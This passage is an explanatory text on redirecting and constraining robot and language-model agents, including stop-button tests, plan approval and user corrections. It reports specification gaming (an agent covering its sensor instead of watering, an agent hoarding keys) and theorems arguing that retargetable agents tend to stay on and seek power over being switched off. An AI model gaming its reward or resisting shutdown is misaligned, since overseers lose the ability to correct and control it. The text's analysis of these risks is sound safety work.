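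So far, the law does little to fill either gap. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other governance instruments, and only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, but does not clearly require the organisations that use them to put the oversight measures into practice. The European Union has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. None of the forty instruments fully sets out when a system may restart, although someone has to decide this after every stop, including stops the machine makes itself.

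## Giving each kind of agent new goals and limits

People who restart a stopped agent often want it to do something different. How they change its goal depends on where the agent stores it, and some agents do not store it in any one place.

The three-layer delivery robot reaches the ward because a lamp hangs there and the layer that looks for the lamp overrides corridor-following. Its program contains no statement of the goal. Staff can change the destination by moving the lamp, but almost any other change requires an engineer to alter the behaviours or their order of priority.

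A decision-theoretic robot's utility function is separate from its world model, so an engineer can replace it without changing the map, the travel times or the search program. The new goal takes effect the next time the robot plans. A bold robot may not plan again until the end of its trip. If the robot looks up its moves in a table, someone has to compute a new table before the new goal takes effect.

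A trained policy can receive its goal as an input. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write such a policy as π(*a* | *h*, *o*, *g*, *c*), the probability of action *a* given the agent's internal state *h*, its latest observation *o*, the user's goal *g* and the user's constraints *c*. A user can change the goal by typing one sentence. However, the agent's actions depend on *g* and *c* only to the extent that it was trained to follow them, and this dependence can weaken during a long task. Chen and colleagues describe agents that keep taking plausible steps after losing track of the original goal.

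### Keeping the robot out of a ward at night

Suppose the fastest route from the pharmacy to the surgical ward runs through the children's ward, and the hospital wants the robot to avoid that ward between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m.

The reactive robot needs a clock, a marker at the entrance to the children's ward, and a new behaviour: "at night, turn away from this marker". The engineer then has to decide where the behaviour ranks. If it ranks below heading for the lamp, the robot drives in whenever the lamp is visible through the doorway. If it ranks higher, the robot turns away until the marker is out of view, then detects the lamp again and turns back, and it may repeat this all night. To prevent that, the engineer has to add another behaviour that keeps the robot on the detour until it has passed the ward. Collision avoidance must still override both new behaviours, so the engineer has to test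 the combinations again.

For the planner, the engineer can add a penalty to the utility function. The route through the ward takes 4 minutes and the detour takes 7, and each minute costs the robot one point. With a penalty of 2 for entering the ward at night, the scores are:

Through the ward: −4 − 2 = −6

Detour: −7

The robot still drives through the ward. With a penalty of 4, the ward route scores −8 and the robot takes the detour. The route switches at a penalty of 3. Someone who set the penalty to 2 and watched the robot for a week might conclude that it was ignoring the new rule, although it had included the penalty in every calculation.

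Staff could add "stay out of the children's ward at night" to the instructions of a robot run by a language model. This takes the least work of the three methods but gives the least assurance that the robot will comply, because nobody can calculate from the sentence what the robot will do.

### Penalties and hard limits

A penalty lowers the score of any plan that breaks a rule, but the planner still chooses that plan if every alternative scores worse. If a broken lift lengthens the detour to 9 minutes, the robot with a penalty of 4 goes back to driving through the ward, because that route scores −8 and the detour scores −9. The hospital may accept this for urgent insulin, but less readily for a box of gloves.

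Changes elsewhere in the utility function can also cancel a penalty's effect. Suppose the pharmacy later decides that late deliveries matter more and deducts two points per minute instead of one. The ward route now scores −8 − 4 = −12 and the detour scores −14, so the robot drives past the sleeping children again, even though the ward penalty hasn't changed.

A hard limit removes the forbidden routes from the planner's options, so the planner never sends the robot through the ward at night, however much the pharmacy cares about speed. If the detour is blocked, the robot has no permitted route left, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether it should wait or call someone.

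Hard limits have to allow for uncertainty. On any route near the ward, a porter might push the robot through the doorway to make room for a bed. If the limit requires the chance of this to be zero, the planner may find no permitted route. A designer can cap the chance at 1% instead. The planner would then reject a 6-minute route past the open doorway that has a 2% chance of ending in the ward, and take the 7-minute detour, which has a 0.1% chance.

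The wording of the limit also matters. If a robot must never *be* in the ward at night but is still inside at nine, it has no permitted plan, and it may stay among the beds until six. A limit on *entering* the ward at night would let it leave.

Software or hardware outside the agent can enforce a limit on any architecture. The ward's automatic door, for example, could stay closed to the robot at night. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, recommend this approach for language-model agents because ordinary instructions leave too much open. "Handle my travel" doesn't specify how much the agent may spend or whether it may buy a nonrefundable ticket. They propose translating such requests into machine-enforceable permissions that specify the resources the agent may use, the operations it may perform, and limits on money and time. The agent should still have information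 about the limit, because a robot whose planner has no record of the locked door will drive up to it every night and start the detour late.

### Misstated goals

A planner's goal is easy to replace, but the planner pursues a badly stated goal as thoroughly as a well-stated one. Suppose the engineer implements the limit by marking the main door of the children's ward as closed on the night map, but forgets the side door by the kitchen. The planner searches every route on the map, so if the route through the side door takes 5 minutes and the detour takes 7, it sends the robot through the ward. The reactive robot would have turned away at the main door without looking for another way in.

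Training can exploit a misstated goal too, because it searches for whatever scores well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts an experiment in which an agent received rewards for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Even when the reward is right, a trained agent may learn a different goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

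The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a far more capable system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Thorstad replies that such examples assume the designer has to write the goal as a crude formula, whereas language models understand much of what people mean. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o Russell's goal and asked whether it would infect people to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

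This is a good reply to the idea that a capable machine must take its instructions literally. But one answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a model does midway through a long task, and it doesn't help with the delivery robot's planner, which has only a map and a utility function.

### Retargetable agents and the tendency to keep options

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) make a more general argument that being easy to redirect is itself a source of risk. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and chooses among outcomes. They call the procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from the first set to the second.

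The delivery robot can end its shift switched off at its dock or still running at one of three wards. Suppose the engineer assigns the utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 to these four outcomes, which can be done in 24 ways. Being off gets the 10 in only 6 of them, so a robot that picks the best outcome stays on in the other 18. This is because each assignment that ranks being off highest has a counterpart for every ward that ranks that ward highest instead. The same reasoning is behind Krakovna and Kramár's figure of one in five.

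Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version. Let *A* be a set of outcomes, such as being off, and *B* another set, such as running at one of the wards. Suppose that *n* rearrangements each turn every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*, and that no two produce the same setting. Then, among all the rearranged versions of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour *B* as favour *A*. Since an agent that is off can reach no further outcomes, *B* usually contains the outcomes that require staying on and keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli call moving towards such outcomes seeking power, where power means being well placed to achieve many different goals.

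An earlier theorem by Turner and others covered only agents that choose optimally. The newer one doesn't require any planning. It applies to a learner that tries actions at random for a while and then repeats the one with the best record. It also applies to a robot that aims for the worst outcome, since being off is worst in only 6 of the 24 cases. But the choice must change with the setting. A procedure that always picks the same outcome is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

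An agent also has to be capable enough to reach the other outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing its reward can't retarget it to anything beyond that room. Algorithms that explore better can be retargeted further. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they improve, because people value algorithms that can learn many different tasks.

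They also list cases where the result gives no cause for concern. The agent's goals may match people's interests, its choices may not be retargetable, or it may be retargetable only over immediate actions, which they consider both less worrying and less useful. The last case describes the reactive delivery robot fairly well. An engineer can change "turn left at the marker" to "turn right", but no such change makes the robot choose between being on and being off. The argument is about agents like the planner, which staff can give a new goal in a minute.

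Thorstad's objections address the earlier theorem, but he expects many of them to carry over. One, which resembles his reply to Krakovna and Kramár, is that we can learn little about an actual agent by counting rearranged goals unless the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other goals.

Another objection is that the count depends on how someone describes the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. For the delivery robot, suppose "off" becomes ten outcomes that differ only in the colour of a standby light. A form of "off" is then best in ten-thirteenths of the possible assignments, because ten of the thirteen outcomes are now forms of "off". By the earlier reasoning, most robots would now aim to be off, and designers could fix the problem easily by adding more versions of "off".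 But if that reasoning fails because the colour of a light would hardly matter to a robot, then counting outcomes was never a reliable guide.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, draws its utility function at random without favouring any outcome, and concludes that power is useful for most goals. But one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without already knowing something about its goals, so the result may predict little. It predicts more when an agent, unlike one choosing between two corridors, has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

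Thorstad is right that a hospital can't use the theorem to estimate how likely its robot is to resist being switched off, but the theorem is still a reason to be careful about replacing goals. A planner that passed its tests with one utility function may not pass them with the next, because the new goal may make staying on worth more. The hospital should therefore repeat its stop-button tests whenever it gives the planner a new kind of task.

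### Changing a request midway

People also change their minds while an agent is working. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well language-model agents cope with this on websites. They started from 165 tasks on five kinds of site: a forum, a code-hosting service, a shop, the shop's management system and a map. For each task, a language model wrote a faulty first request and a later message that put it right, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The message did one of three things:

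- An addition supplied a missing detail.
- A revision corrected a mistake.
- A retraction withdrew an unnecessary condition.

The agent began on the faulty request. After 60% of the steps it had taken in an uninterrupted run, it received the message and carried on from where it was. The case counts that Zou and colleagues report give these success rates:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
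|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The agents used the messages. Opus achieved what the user actually wanted in about 54% of the revision tasks with the correction and about 2% without it. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and further actions added little. When agents failed both with and without an added detail, their runs were also often longer with it. Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average in these cases.

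A typical failure was to acknowledge the new information but keep acting on the old. In one task, the agent had to compare walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh. It had already entered a starting point when the user added that the trip began at Randyland, a different place in the city. One agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. Another changed the form and had the site recalculate the routes before answering.

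A route planner is much less prone to this mistake because it recalculates the whole route from its current position and the new goal. A language-model agent has the old request, the new one and all its earlier steps in the same text, and must work out which steps the new request has made obsolete. Some of those steps have also had effects outside the text, such as the entry in the form.

When the researchers spread the missing information over three messages, Opus succeeded in 21% of tasks after the first, 36% after the second and 42% after the third. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third message. That difference is a single task, so it means little by itself, but the third message didn't help.

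These figures don't show how much harm the interruption did. The comparison runs received only the faulty request, never the full and correct one, so some of the failures may be on tasks the agent could not have done anyway. All six models also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The stale form is still a useful warning because it is easy to miss. The agent says it has understood, so someone who reads only that reply has no reason to check further.

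### Plans that people edit and approve

Changing the plan before the agent starts avoids much of this trouble. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for co-planning with web agents. The agent drafts a list of steps, which the user edits directly or asks the agent to change. The agent starts when the user presses "Accept Plan". Co-planning takes the user some time at first but is meant to save more later. It can settle an ambiguous request, and it lets the user contribute knowledge that the agent lacks. The plan on the screen differs from the agent's internal version, so the system has to translate every edit back.

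In the largest of the user experiments, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution or both. People's involvement helped repair flawed plans and fix errors along the way, so the agent could perform better. On some tasks, however, users made a good plan worse. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions.

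It did not make their trust more accurate, which is the most troubling result for plan approval. He and colleagues suggest that the agent's plans sounded plausible even when they were wrong. The model they used is now well out of date, but better models' wrong plans may sound even more plausible.

Many people hardly read agents' plans. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who develop software with agents. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them without scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them half an hour. Even careful reading can miss problems. One agent's plan was impossible because of a network restriction documented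 only in another team's wiki.

Felder and colleagues then built a tool that shows a plan as separate, editable parts, including the assumptions it rests on and the tests the result should pass. Sixteen developers used it and the ordinary plan modes of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. With the new tool, they commented more on what the software should do and how to check it, and less on how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control, though reviewing took longer. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) reports a similar effect for spreadsheets, where planning together improved how 24 users perceived their work with the agent. A feeling of control is weaker evidence than fewer mistakes, and the findings of He and colleagues suggest that people can help plan and still trust a wrong result.

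Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which often departed from their plans. The agents fixed more faults when given good plans, but did worse with poor plans than with no plan.

The timing of approval matters as much as the form of the plan. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent that asks only after taking an irreversible step is notifying people, who no longer have any control over that step. For example, a delivery robot might ask to pass through the children's ward only after it has entered and woken the patients. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recommends letting users review and edit plans beforehand, and pause, stop and roll back the agent as it works, especially when it can use up time, login credentials or real opportunities before anyone looks.

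Asking for approval before every step doesn't work, because people stop reading the questions. Zhu and Cai add that someone who approves a broad plan can't catch a wrong detail in a single command, and that someone shown hundreds of commands may miss the one that matters. Chen and colleagues list five degrees of oversight, from weakest to strongest: keeping a log, checking results afterwards, previewing the plan, confirming each step, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. They would choose among these based on how much damage an action could do as well as how difficult the task is.

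The agent's architecture determines who has to find the right moment to ask for approval. A planner can find it by itself if its model marks the irreversible steps, because those steps appear in the plan before the robot reaches them. In a behaviour tree, the designer must put a condition such as "has a nurse confirmed?" directly before each irreversible action. For a language-model agent, the harness should hold back such a command until somebody approves it, since a model told to ask first may still act without asking.
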